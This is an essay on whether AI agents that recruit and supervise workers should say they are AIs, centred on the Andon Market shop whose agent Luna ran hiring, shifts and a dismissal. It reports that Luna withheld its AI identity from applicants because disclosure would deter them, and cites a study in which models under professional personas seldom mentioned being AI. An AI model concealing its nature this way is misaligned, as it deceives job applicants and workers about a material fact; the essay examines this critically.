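# Should an AI that hires and supervises people tell them it is an AI?

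## AI systems that recruit and manage people

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and can use tools such as email, a telephone line or a payment card. Some businesses now use agents to write job advertisements, interview applicants, make offers, set shifts and recommend dismissals, work that personnel departments and shop managers used to do. The applicants and workers do not always know that they are dealing with an AI. Whether the agent should tell them is now a practical question, as a small shop in San Francisco shows.

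The shop is Andon Market, in the Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened it in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease and, as SFist (2026) reported, gave the agent a corporate credit card and told it to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to make much money. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), Backlund said they wanted to see how AI models behave in situations likely to become common. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw little purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up. His suspicion is worth keeping in mind because most of what anyone knows about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which gains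 from the attention, though much of what the company has released reflects badly on its own agent.

Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model. SFist's coverage of the launch and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, published after the summer dismissal, both give the version as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The hiring

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed. The Next Web reports that the agent interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Two people took full-time jobs, according to Fortune (2026). A part-time worker who spoke to Pirate Wires counted three hires, including himself, so Fortune's figure may leave out part-timers. ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* describes Felix Johnson, who became the store lead, as Luna's first employee.

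The AI agent Luna said that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The Next Web reports that in interviews, Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if the applicant asked directly.

Luna's explanation contains two reasons, confusion and deterrence. A sentence or two in the advertisement could probably have dealt with the confusion by explaining that an AI runs the shop, that a company employs the staff, and whom to call if something goes wrong. If good applicants would turn away on learning that the manager is an AI, then the fact matters to them, and Luna withheld it for that very reason, which bears on whether the silence was deceptive. But Luna offered no evidence for its forecast that applicants would be deterred, and some applicants seem to be evidence against it. Computer science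 students applied out of curiosity, and Luna rejected them because they had no retail experience. They were presumably curious about the AI, in which case at least a few people had found out or guessed what was running the shop and applied because of it. Telling everyone might have changed the mix of applicants as much as the number.

Andon Labs was open about all of this. Its launch post, summarised in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, gives the non-disclosure as an example of troubling behaviour by the agent. According to the summary, Luna did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt the chances of hiring them. If this is accurate, the behaviour looks worse, because the candidates who most objected to an AI boss were the least likely to be told they would have one.

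Luna's behavior on the telephone roughly fit an answer-if-asked rule, which lets an AI stay silent about what it is but forbids it to deny this when someone sincerely asks. Such a rule could help only applicants who got a call, and they would first have had to suspect something during a few minutes' talk about a shop job. Anyone whom Luna turned down without a call had no chance to ask. Up-front disclosure, meaning a statement in the advertisement or at first contact that the recruiter is an AI, would have reached every applicant.

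By the time reporters visited, the staff already knew they worked for an AI, Luna. Johnson told ABC7 News that working for it had "been as good as it can be." He said Luna was "pretty confident" and always wanted to know what was going on in the store.

### Shifts, cameras and a dismissal

After choosing the shop's staff, Luna began directing them. The agent monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email and telephone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Johnson and his colleagues greet customers and restock the shelves, which Luna cannot do. To buy something, customers pick up a wired telephone and talk to Luna.

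Luna, the AI agent, had scheduling problems from the start, though reports differ on the details. SFist reported that it prepared the business for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. The Next Web reported that the problem came a day later, when Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. ABC7 News mentions a longer gap of three days. In any of these versions, Luna could accidentally leave workers without shifts.

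The employees also depended on Luna for permission. In June, two visitors from the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or any other form of payment, because nobody had authorised it. Even with Luna offline, the employee had less authority over the till than Luna did. It took the visitors about two weeks of emails to get two mugs, which arrived broken.

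On paper, Luna could fire staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, answers the question of whether Luna can fire people with "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly". If performance became a problem, Luna would "work with them first". The same page says that if the store failed, the failure would be Luna's own, and that no team of engineers was secretly running the store.

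That promise lasted only until the first dismissal, of an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the news as a TIME exclusive in mid-August 2026, though The Next Web credits Business Insider with the first report. The dismissal seems to have happened in July, according to a Chinese summary of the TIME article, 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026).

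Months earlier, Luna had written a staff handbook that included an attendance policy. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to store older material and search for it when needed. The handbook was no longer in the text Luna was processing, and nothing prompted Luna to look for it. Petersson said this was why Luna missed the pattern of lateness.

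A member of Andon Labs' staff then asked Luna to find and read the handbook. Luna noticed the lateness and proposed a formal warning. The staff member replied that people from the lab had already spoken to the employee in person several times, without result. When asked to reconsider whether the employee was still right for the job, Luna recommended that the company "part ways" with them. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports that Luna proposed the formal warning first and that the dismissal came only after further human prompting.

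Andon Labs calls this the first known case in which a large language model, acting as a manager, made the final decision to fire someone. "Final decision" seems overstated, since Luna acted only when a human prompted it and humans at the lab reviewed the result.

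## Lying, misleading, staying silent and telling

Luna interviewed one of the shop's workers by phone, and the call went smoothly until near the end, when Luna revealed that it was an AI. The worker told a reporter for Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that she found this jarring. She had apparently taken Luna for a human until then, though nothing in her account suggests that Luna said anything false. Whether Luna deceived her depends on whether saying nothing can count as deceiving.

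### What an AI recruiter can do about its identity

An AI recruiter is an AI system that itself contacts, interviews or selects job applicants. It can handle the fact that it is an AI in at least six ways, from the least open to the most:

1. Denying it. An applicant asks, "Am I talking to a real person?", and the system answers yes.
2. Implying that it is human. Nobody asks, but the system gives a human first name and surname, mentions a childhood in Fresno, or blames a broken camera for the missing picture on a video call.
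3. Staying silent. The system invents nothing about itself and volunteers nothing, and if someone asks, it changes the subject.
4. Following an answer-if-asked rule. The system volunteers nothing, but tells the truth once someone sincerely asks.
5. Telling people at the start of contact, in the first lines of a call or an email.
6. Telling them in the job advertisement, before they have put any time into applying.

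The list is ordered by how much the applicant knows and how early. This order is only a rough guide to how wrong each one is, since an invented life story could do more damage than a one-word denial. An invented detail can also be harmless. Claudius, an earlier agent that Andon Labs and Anthropic put in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to The Next Web, but its customers were Anthropic staff, who presumably knew it was an AI.

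An agent can also stay silent about being an AI without anyone having decided that it should. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested models given a persona, meaning a name, voice and manner, by an operator, the business that deploys a model and gives it instructions. The questions prompted the models to talk about themselves but didn't directly ask whether they were AIs. With no persona, or with instructions to be an AI assistant, the models mentioned being an AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of responses. With a professional persona, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, they did so in 36.2%. For some models, the rate differed by 55 to 69 percentage points between personas. An operator who writes "you are Luna, the store manager" might therefore get an agent that doesn't mention being an AI, though a store manager persona could behave differently from a surgeon persona.

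### Four definitions

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Because a lie requires a statement, a "lie of omission" is not a lie under this definition. Silence counts as a statement only where people already understand it as an answer. For example, Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror in California, stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a "no", and Meza was guilty of perjury.

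Misleading is broader than lying. Many philosophers use the word for causing a false belief by any means, on purpose or by accident, and that is the sense used here. One deliberate form is the palter, a true statement told to deceive. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

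Deceiving someone, on the traditional definition, means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike a lie, which is still a lie if nobody believes it, deception has to succeed. It also doesn't require words, since a person can deceive by wearing a police uniform, faking an accent or packing a bag as though about to travel. Most of the dispute is about what else the definition should cover. A common amendment adds causing someone to go on believing something false. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also included merely allowing someone to go on believing it.

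Withholding information means having it and not giving it. By itself, this leaves the other person ignorant but not mistaken. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is hasn't made the error of thinking it is Riga. Mahon objects to Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition on these grounds, arguing that keeping people "in the dark" may be wrong but gives them no false belief.

These definitions distinguish the ways an AI can imply that it is human. "My camera is broken" is a lie if the system has no camera, even though it doesn't mention AI or humans. "You won't see me on video today" is true, but it is a palter if the point is to stop the applicant wondering. Using a human first name can mislead or deceive, but it isn't a lie because a name is not a statement.

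These accounts of lying and deception were written with people in mind, and nobody has settled whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. That is less of a problem for lying than it seems, because several philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive, and some think it is enough to assert what one believes to be false (Fallis 2010, *Lying and Deception*). A model that calls itself an AI in nearly every neutral test plainly has the information that it is one, so if it tells an applicant it is human, it has done what we would call lying in a person. Intention matters more for deception by silence, and it may be easier to find in the operator, who certainly has intentions and who chose the model's voice, name and instructions.

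### When silence deceives

Chisholm and Feehan's definition of deception is too broad. On their account, I deceive you if I knowingly leave you unaware of an earthquake abroad. Under a narrower test, silence is deceptive only if the silent party knows that the other person believes something false, benefits from that belief, and has a duty to correct it.

The knowledge condition excludes honest oversights. An operator who has never considered that callers might take its software for a person has misled them without deceiving them, though this may no longer be true once someone complains. Benefit is the least essential of the three conditions, since someone could deceive out of spite or habit. It matters mainly as evidence that the silence was deliberate.

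Most of the disagreement is about whether the AI has a duty to speak. A poker player has no duty to tell her opponent that he has misread her hand, even though she profits from his mistake. A landlord who knows that a tenant wrongly thinks the heating works does have a duty to correct the mistake before the tenant signs for the flat, because the tenant is relying on the landlord for facts about the flat and cannot easily check them. A job interview is more like renting the flat than playing poker, because the applicant has come partly to learn what the job is, including who will be giving the orders.

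*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, a page of extracts from the philosopher's work, includes a stricter definition of deception. Ellin counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. But he adds that a deliberate deceiver must want the person to draw that conclusion, so tolerating their mistake would not be enough.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) defend the answer-if-asked rule in *Disclosure By Design*, a paper led from the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that models should state plainly that they are AIs whenever a user directly asks. An operator can remove an on-screen label or a recorded announcement at the start of a call, but a habit trained into the model remains wherever the model is used. The rule also allows role-play for people who want it, and lets anyone check in the middle of a conversation.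 These are good reasons to make the rule a minimum, and Gausen and colleagues do not propose that it replace other kinds of disclosure. They are weaker reasons for requiring nothing more in hiring, because people don't apply for jobs to take part in role-play, and an applicant who is confident that the interviewer is human has no reason to ask.

### Hard cases

A realistic voice can mislead applicants even if it says nothing about what it is. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?*, the researcher Brian Jabarian agrees that the AI interviewer he studied has the intonation of regular speech. On a telephone, applicants have little else to go on, and such a voice is evidence of a human speaker much as a uniform is evidence of a police officer. If the operator chose the voice because applicants understand it better, it misleads some of them without deceiving them. But I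 think that reason no longer excuses the operator once they know applicants are fooled and keep the voice without adding a sentence of explanation.

An email signed "Luna" is weaker evidence. Plenty of software, including Alexa and Siri, has a woman's first name, and a shopper who gets a delivery notice from "Luna" may not picture a person. In an interview invitation signed "Luna, Store Manager", the job title misleads more than the name does, because almost every store manager an applicant has met was a person. Adding "AI agent" to the signature would fix this.

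Suppose a human phones an applicant and reads out a rejection that an AI decided on. The applicant knows she is speaking to a human but wrongly believes that a human made the decision. Telling her that the caller is human wouldn't correct that mistake. If the caller said "I've decided not to take this further", that would be a lie, and "we've decided" could be a palter. The applicant hasn't been given notice of automated decisions, meaning the information that software assesses her or decides about her.

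Having an AI draft messages for a human manager who approves each one is mostly innocent. Managers have long signed letters that secretaries wrote, and the reader's main belief, that the manager stands behind the letter, is true. It stops being true when the manager approves messages without thinking. If she approves 200 rejections in a minute, she hasn't read them, and her signature misleads applicants about who judged them.

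It is harder for a machine to tell when someone is joking. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected thousands of ways of asking "are you a robot?", along with remarks that only resemble the question. They labelled "if you are human, tell me your shoe size" as ambiguous, since the speaker may be testing or teasing. Amazon's Alexa sometimes answered the question playfully, by comparing itself to the aurora borealis. People in their survey rated that reply 3.6 out of 7 for appropriateness, compared with 6.3 for "I am a chatbot". An AI recruiter that cannot tell whether the question is sincere should answer plainly, because a joking reply can leave someone misinformed about a prospective boss, whereas a plain answer to a joke is only briefly awkward.

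Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, which the system must answer truthfully, but "Are you a woman?" as a question about a role that it may play. This distinction works for a companion app, but in a job interview, an AI that says it is a woman has effectively told the applicant that it is human.

### Whether Luna deceived its applicants

The case against Luna's silence in the interviews has five premises.

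Premise 1: Some applicants believed that they were talking to a human.

Premise 2: Luna had the information to expect this.

Premise 3: Luna kept silent so that applicants would not drop out.

Premise 4: The fact was material, meaning that it could reasonably change a person's decision to apply for, accept or stay in a job.

Premise 5: A recruiter has a duty to correct an applicant's false belief about a material fact.

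Conclusion: Luna deceived those applicants by omission.

The first premise is fairly well supported. The worker who spoke to Sources found the news jarring, which she probably wouldn't have if she had known all along, and Il Sole 24 Ore also faults Luna for a lack of transparency at the start of interviews. Some applicants did know, but according to Ryan, in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?*, the curious students never got an interview, so the people interviewed were probably less likely to know.

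Luna's own explanation supports the second premise. An agent that expects disclosure to put people off is assuming that they do not already know.

The third is the weakest. Luna's remark was about the job listing, where disclosure would deter people "before they even read the role". That could be a view about when to tell people, which is compatible with telling everyone on the phone. A language model's account of its own conduct may also be a plausible story composed afterwards. But according to the summary of Andon Labs' launch post, Luna left out that it was an AI when disclosure would hurt the chances of a hire, which is a motive for silence during the calls as well.

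There is some outside evidence for the fourth premise. Job seekers told Fortune (2025) that they would rather miss an opportunity than sit through an AI interview. But these were only a few people, and they objected to a fifteen-minute interview with an AI rather than to having an AI manager for as long as they held the job. Luna's own forecast that disclosure would deter good applicants is better evidence.

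The fifth premise is a moral claim, and someone who thinks applicants should look after themselves will reject it. I think the comparison with the landlord is strong enough to support it, at least for facts that the applicant has no ordinary way of finding out.

The best defence of Luna starts from the difference between not knowing something and believing something false. Someone reading an advertisement for a shop assistant probably forms no belief about whether the manager is human, because the question does not come up. Luna is not known to have lied to applicants, and reportedly answered when they asked. The worker who found the disclosure jarring still heard it before the call ended, so she could have turned the job down. Ellin's version requires wanting people to believe the manager is human, which is different from wanting them to read about a job with an open mind.

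This defence works for the advertisement. Luna was at fault for withholding a material fact, but on the narrower definitions it did not deceive. The defence works less well for the calls. Someone who spends ten minutes answering questions from a humanlike voice forms a belief about who is asking them, and Luna's silence sustained that belief. On the available accounts, Luna did not lie to these applicants. But it probably deceived those who took it for human, for as long as it left them uncorrected. The third premise makes this uncertain. Anyone who doubts that a language model can intend anything should say instead that Luna misled them, and ask what Andon Labs knew at the time.

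### What else a worker may need to know

Identity disclosure, telling people that the party they are dealing with is an AI, answers one question. Gros and colleagues proposed that a complete reply to "are you a robot?" should also name who made the system and what it is for, and perhaps how to report a problem. Their survey found no clear preference for the longer replies over a plain "I am a chatbot". But the participants were rating short exchanges with an imaginary chatbot, and none of them depended on it for wages. A worker has more to find out:

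| What the person learns | What it would cover at Andon Market | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter or manager is an AI | Luna is an AI agent | In the advertisement, or at first contact |
| What the AI decides | Which decisions Luna makes alone and which need human approval | Before accepting the job, and at any serious decision |
| What the AI records | What Luna sees through the cameras, and what it keeps | Before the first shift |
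| Who the legal employer is | Andon Labs | Before accepting the job |
| How to reach a human | A name and number at Andon Labs | From first contact onwards |

People can easily misidentify the legal employer, the company that owes the worker wages and legal duties. Fortune and The Next Web name Andon Labs, while Il Sole 24 Ore names Andon Market. Given that journalists disagree, a new employee could easily be unsure whom to pursue over a missing payment. Monitoring affects workers more routinely. Ryan, citing NBC News, describes how Luna saw a worker using a phone during a slow hour and then tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Knowing that Luna was an AI would not have alerted that worker to the camera. Workers most need a human contact when the agent fails, as Luna did when it went offline in June.

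Even a true statement of identity can mislead people about who decides. Imagine that Luna opens every interview with "I am an AI, and I run this shop." A woman takes the job and, months later, asks whether the shop could close an hour earlier on Tuesdays so that she can collect her son from school. Luna says no. Remembering the interview, she assumes the answer is final and starts looking for other work. Yet Luna told Sherwood News that it takes changes to store hours to a board for sign-off, and that Leah Stamm, a member of Andon Labs' staff, handles certain approvals, so there were people she could have asked. If Luna or Andon Labs had chosen the opening line to keep workers from approaching those people, it would have been a palter, a true statement intended to mislead. Without that intention, it would still have misled her. A second sentence saying which decisions go to the board and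 how to contact it would have prevented the mistake.

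## Why authority over a worker may change the duty to tell

A customer who thinks Luna is human loses little by the mistake. She may feel foolish for having chatted with a program, but she still gets her candle. An employee who makes the same mistake may lose more, because Luna sets her hours and can recommend her dismissal. Many people would say that Luna therefore has a stronger duty to be open with the employee than with the customer. Some of the reasons for this view are stronger than others.

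An AI assistant works for the person talking to it, like a chatbot that drafts their letters, while an AI manager directs, assesses or disciplines people at work.

Premise 1: An AI recruiter or AI manager helps to settle whether someone has work, and on what terms.

Premise 2: That person depends on the work and cannot easily go elsewhere.

Premise 3: Asking an interviewer or a boss whether it is an AI carries a risk that asking an assistant does not.

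Premise 4: To challenge a decision, people need to know who or what made it, and who answers for it.

The fifth premise is that anyone with power over someone's livelihood owes that person the information they need to protect themselves, if it is easy to give and risky to ask for.

An AI that recruits or manages people, or the business that deploys it, has a duty to tell them they are dealing with an AI before they ask. An AI assistant may only have to answer honestly when asked.

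Premise 5 is the moral claim. Someone who thinks employers owe workers only their wages and compliance with the law will reject it, and facts about AI are unlikely to change their mind.

### Stakes and dependence

In *Private Government*, the second of her 2015 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most modern workplaces are governments. By her definition, a government exists wherever some people have the authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, so companies can be governments too. The government is private if those in charge treat their orders, and their reasons for punishing people, as none of the workers' business. Anderson compares dismissal to exile and quitting to emigration, but most workers who quit can only move to another workplace run the same way.

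Anderson was writing about chief executives and supervisors, but her definition fits an AI manager well enough. An employer who hides that a supervisor is an AI is treating one more thing as none of the workers' business. This is basic information, since even people in badly run workplaces usually know who supervises them. But disclosure would end only that secrecy. A shop could tell workers that their manager is an AI and still change the rota without notice.

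Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* comes closer to supporting a duty to tell. She starts from what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to put their interests to those who decide, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. In her view, this matters most in hierarchies people cannot avoid. Firms can count as unavoidable, even though nobody has to work for any particular one, because the benefits of taking part are so high.

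This is easier to accept for employees than for applicants. An applicant to Andon Market could apply elsewhere, but an employee may have already turned down other jobs, arranged childcare around her shifts and come to need a reference from the shop.

Workers' dependence on a job also limits what disclosure can do for them. Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in the datafied workplace*, point out that disclosure tends to work least well where power is most unequal. Someone with two weeks' rent in the bank will probably take the job whether the manager is a human or an AI. If disclosure helped only by letting people walk away, it would be least useful to the workers who most need protection. To be useful to them, it has to help them do something while staying in the job, such as appeal against a decision.

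### The cost of asking

Someone using an assistant can ask repeatedly, even rudely, whether it is a person, and then close the window. A job applicant who asks an interviewer the same question takes a risk. If the interviewer is human, she has implied that he sounds like a machine. If it is an AI that scores the conversation, she does not know whether the question will count against her. Either way, she may seem difficult to someone who could soon be her boss.

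The risk of offending someone by asking whether they are an AI grows as the imitation improves. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a one in ten chance that the voice on the telephone is an AI. If she asks, she will probably be asking a human, and may insult the person who decides whether she gets the job. If the voice were cruder and she put the chance at nine in ten, her question would rarely offend anyone. So a rule that an AI must identify itself only if asked protects applicants least when the system is most convincing, which is when they most need protection.

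The evidence on whether people hold back is indirect. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports workshops about AI agents that copy a particular manager. One manager observed that workers may have requests and "not dare to say them directly". Another participant imagined that applicants would be more comfortable asking an agent sensitive questions than asking a manager, because the agent would be patient and would not judge them. These imagined applicants know they are talking to an agent, and an applicant who took it for a human would not feel that comfort, so the example counts less against Premise 3 than it seems to. If AI interviewers do make awkward questions easier, employers have to say that the interviewer is an AI to get the benefit. All of this evidence comes from people imagining scenes, which may be a poor guide to what applicants do.

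*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) covers a related case, freelancers who use AI in work for clients. The freelancers' most common practice, at 39%, was to mention it only if the client asked. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer the information, but under 9% of freelancers said they would. Clients pay the freelancers and can ask without much fear, yet a good number still wanted to be told unprompted. An applicant has less power, and so has more reason to want the same. However, about 41% of the clients thought disclosure was unnecessary, and a freelancer using an AI tool is very different from an AI boss.

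An employer could keep the answer-if-asked rule and promise that no question will count against anyone. That might help with questions about pay or parental leave. But an interviewer who says "you may ask whether I am an AI, and we won't hold it against you" has more or less revealed that it is one.

### Whom to hold responsible

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. According to Vredenburgh, the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Diez, in *From Hire to Fire*, describes an Amazon Flex driver whom an automated system abruptly cut off in 2021, after years of high performance. When the driver complained, he or she received generic, automated replies.

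Both the teachers and the driver needed a person with the power to review their cases, not just the knowledge that software was involved. So Premise 4 supports having the AI name the legal employer and a human contact, as well as say that it is an AI.

Identity disclosure still helps a worker, because she then knows what sort of mistake to look for. Luna lost track of the attendance policy in its own staff handbook. According to The Next Web, it gave the employee who was late warnings and extra training for months but took no contractual action. A worker who knows that her boss is an AI can ask whether it has looked up the handbook, or the shift swap it agreed to last month. She is also less likely to take such a lapse for dishonesty or spite than if she thought her boss was human.

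Seth Lazar argues more generally, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), that having authority over people depends partly on their being able to find out that it is genuine. To do so, they need to understand how those in power reach decisions, and who makes them. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them tells you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

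A new employee who gets an email from "Luna" telling her to stay until nine is in a similar position if she does not know what Luna is or who put it in charge. The comparison is limited because Lazar is mainly concerned with power that a democratic public authorises, and shop managers are not elected. He thinks those who hold such power owe explanations primarily to that public and only secondarily to the individual. But he also thinks similar standards have some force wherever the stakes are comparably high and someone uses power to govern, which gives some support to a shop worker's claim to an explanation.

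The problem is worst when workers can see no company responsible for the agent. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where AI agents hire people for errands. Workers there cannot see whether a human or a program is hiring them, and they may have no recourse if something goes wrong. One errand came through an agent's channel under the display name "Clawdia", which would give a worker little to identify the employer in a complaint.

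### Objections

On one view, the AI is only the employer's instrument. A company that plans shifts with a spreadsheet does not consider the spreadsheet its workers' boss, and Luna is the same sort of tool, though it can hold a conversation. Andon Labs employs the workers, with what Fortune describes as guaranteed pay and fair wages, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Petersson also told reporters that the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, according to The Next Web. If all the authority belongs to the lab, an argument from authority seems to have no bearing on what Luna should disclose.

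This is right about wages and legal duties. But a human manager is the company's instrument in the same sense, since she does not pay the staff out of her own pocket and the owner can overrule her, and workers still want to know who she is. Luna also had some freedom to act on its own. *On Running a Real Business* lists employee schedule changes among the decisions that no human approved first. Workers could also mistake Luna for a person, which they would not do with a spreadsheet, so silence about what it is could mislead them. Even if all the authority belongs to the lab, the duty to tell workers then belongs to the lab too, and the lab could meet it by having Luna say in one sentence that it is an AI.

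**Workers are not told most facts about how a manager decides.** A human manager may decide on a hunch, on a consultant's advice or after a bad night's sleep, without telling workers. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, including a specific bureaucratic one. If a worker has no right to know why she lost a shift, it is hard to see why she should have a right to know whether an AI made the decision.

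The answer depends on whether being an AI is a fact about who makes a decision or about how it is made. Workers usually know who their manager is, even where managers don't explain their decisions, and telling them takes one sentence, whereas explaining a decision can take a lot of work. So one can accept Karlan and Kugelberg's conclusion and still think that an AI boss should identify itself. But the objection does limit the argument. Authority alone does not give workers a claim to know the model's version or its full instructions. And when a human manager consults an AI before deciding for herself, the AI looks more like part of how she decides, so the case for telling workers is weaker.

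**A fair AI may treat people better than a biased human.** Human interviewers have favourites and get tired. A participant in the *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* workshops pointed out that leaders who interview many candidates lose focus and forget earlier details. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the late employee much sooner than Luna did. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes Sparks and Jayaram's argument that government by algorithm may protect people from domination better than human rule does, though they recognise it could also make domination worse. Disclosure may harm the applicants it is meant to protect if it drives them away from a fairer interviewer.

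Anderson has a reply to this. She distinguishes several kinds of freedom, including republican freedom, which means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. An absolute monarch's favourites may live very well, but they lack this freedom because he can throw them into a dungeon on a whim. Similarly, a worker whom an AI treats kindly is still in its power if she cannot challenge it. Disclosure alone would not free her, because even a favourite who knows all about the monarch is in his power. So good treatment does not remove the need for accountability, and disclosure matters as one part of accountability.

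Another, more practical reply is that workers and applicants cannot take the AI's fairness for granted. Diez describes a case in which a US regulator alleged that a tutoring company's hiring software automatically rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000. An employer with good evidence that its AI interviewer is fairer than its human ones could tell applicants both that the interviewer is an AI and that it is fairer.

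**Disclosure can shift blame from the company to the machine.** This is the most worrying of the objections, because telling workers could weaken the accountability that is supposed to justify telling them. "The AI decided" is a convenient excuse for an employer. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that "The AI fired a human employee for repeated lateness". That sentence leaves out the humans who prompted the AI's recommendation and carried it out. One worker in the workshops on manager agents expected this, saying of such an agent that "It gives people something to blame". A dismissed employee who believes that a machine was responsible may not bother to complain.

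People can also blame the wrong human. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work, five of them in finance. One banker described having to explain the software's loan refusals, because the customer was sitting in front of the banker and could not question the system.

But silence also misplaces the blame, because workers who think Luna is human will blame a woman who does not exist. It is better to change the wording of the disclosure to something like "Luna, an AI, recommended this. Andon Labs made the decision, and this person can review it." This tells workers about the AI without excusing the company. The objection is a good one against short disclosures such as "I am an AI and I have decided," which invite workers to blame the AI instead of the company.

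### From booking an interview to dismissing someone

How much power an AI needs before it should volunteer that it is an AI depends on which part of the argument one finds convincing. Four cases help distinguish the views: an AI that only schedules interviews, one that interviews while a human decides, one that decides with human review, and one that dismisses people by itself.

| What matters most | Where the duty to tell people unasked starts |
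|---|---|
| The legal employer's authority, with the AI as its instrument | When the AI dismisses people by itself, or human review becomes a formality |
| Stakes and dependence | When the AI decides, even with human review |
| The cost of asking | When the AI interviews |
| Responsibility and appeal | When the AI interviews, if the human decides from its record of the conversation |

An AI that emails an applicant to offer Tuesday at ten or Wednesday at three has little power over her. She can ask what it is without much risk, since she is hoping to impress someone else. The answer-if-asked rule is probably enough here, as long as she can reach a human if neither time suits her. Software that schedules shifts, by contrast, directs people's working days, so it belongs with the managers. A crew member at a chain told Lee and colleagues that he wondered why one colleague was "always, always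 at the bar". He guessed that the scheduling software was favouring faster workers, but he did not know.

The duty to tell most plausibly starts at the interview, even if a human makes the decision afterwards. The applicant is trying to please the interviewer, so she still faces the full risk of asking whether it is an AI. The AI may also choose the follow-up questions and write the summary that the human reads. If it misheard her or cut her off, she can warn the human only if she knows to. People who care mainly about the stakes might say the duty starts only at the decision itself, especially if the human listens to the whole call. But disclosure takes one sentence, and an applicant can't know how carefully anyone will listen.

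Human review changes the third case less than it might seem to. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the AI's recommendation becomes the starting point, and that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." This is one recruiter's account, but the pressure he describes seems plausible in a busy office. At Andon Labs, by contrast, a staff member influenced the AI's recommendation by asking Luna to reconsider its milder proposal. If the employee had been told only that Luna recommended the dismissal, or only that the lab decided on it, they would not have known that both played a part. To contest the decision, they would need to know whether to dispute Luna's reading of the attendance record or the staff member's doubts about keeping them on.

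Someone who sees the AI as an instrument can consistently say that no duty to tell arises while a person really decides. But the person reviewing the AI's recommendations may begin by reading each one and end up approving them all without reading them, and workers cannot see when this change happens. If the duty depended on the quality of the review, only the employer could tell whether it applied, which is a good reason for the duty to begin while a person still really decides.

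Every view in the table requires disclosure when an AI can dismiss people by itself, since the company can no longer point to a person who considered the case. Telling a worker in the dismissal email would be too late, because she may already have spent months trying to satisfy and persuade a boss she misunderstood. An agent that can dismiss people has power over them from their first shift, even if it never dismisses anyone, just as Anderson's king has power over his favourites before he sends anyone to the dungeon. Workers should learn about the agent before they accept the job, while they can still easily refuse it.

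## Whether a worker can consent to a manager they take for human

When someone accepts a job, she lets an employer tell her what to do for much of the week. A manager, unlike a stranger, can tell her to stay until nine because she has agreed to take such instructions. If she believes her manager is human when it is an AI, she may have agreed to less than the employer thinks.

### What valid consent requires

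The theory of consent comes largely from medicine, where it is fairly recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes the advice to doctors in an ancient Hippocratic text: "Conceal most things from the patient". Since the 1970s, writers on medical ethics have instead called for consent from someone who is capable of deciding, knows enough and acts voluntarily. In a list given in another encyclopedia's article on *Informed Consent*, the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress also distinguish being told something from understanding it.

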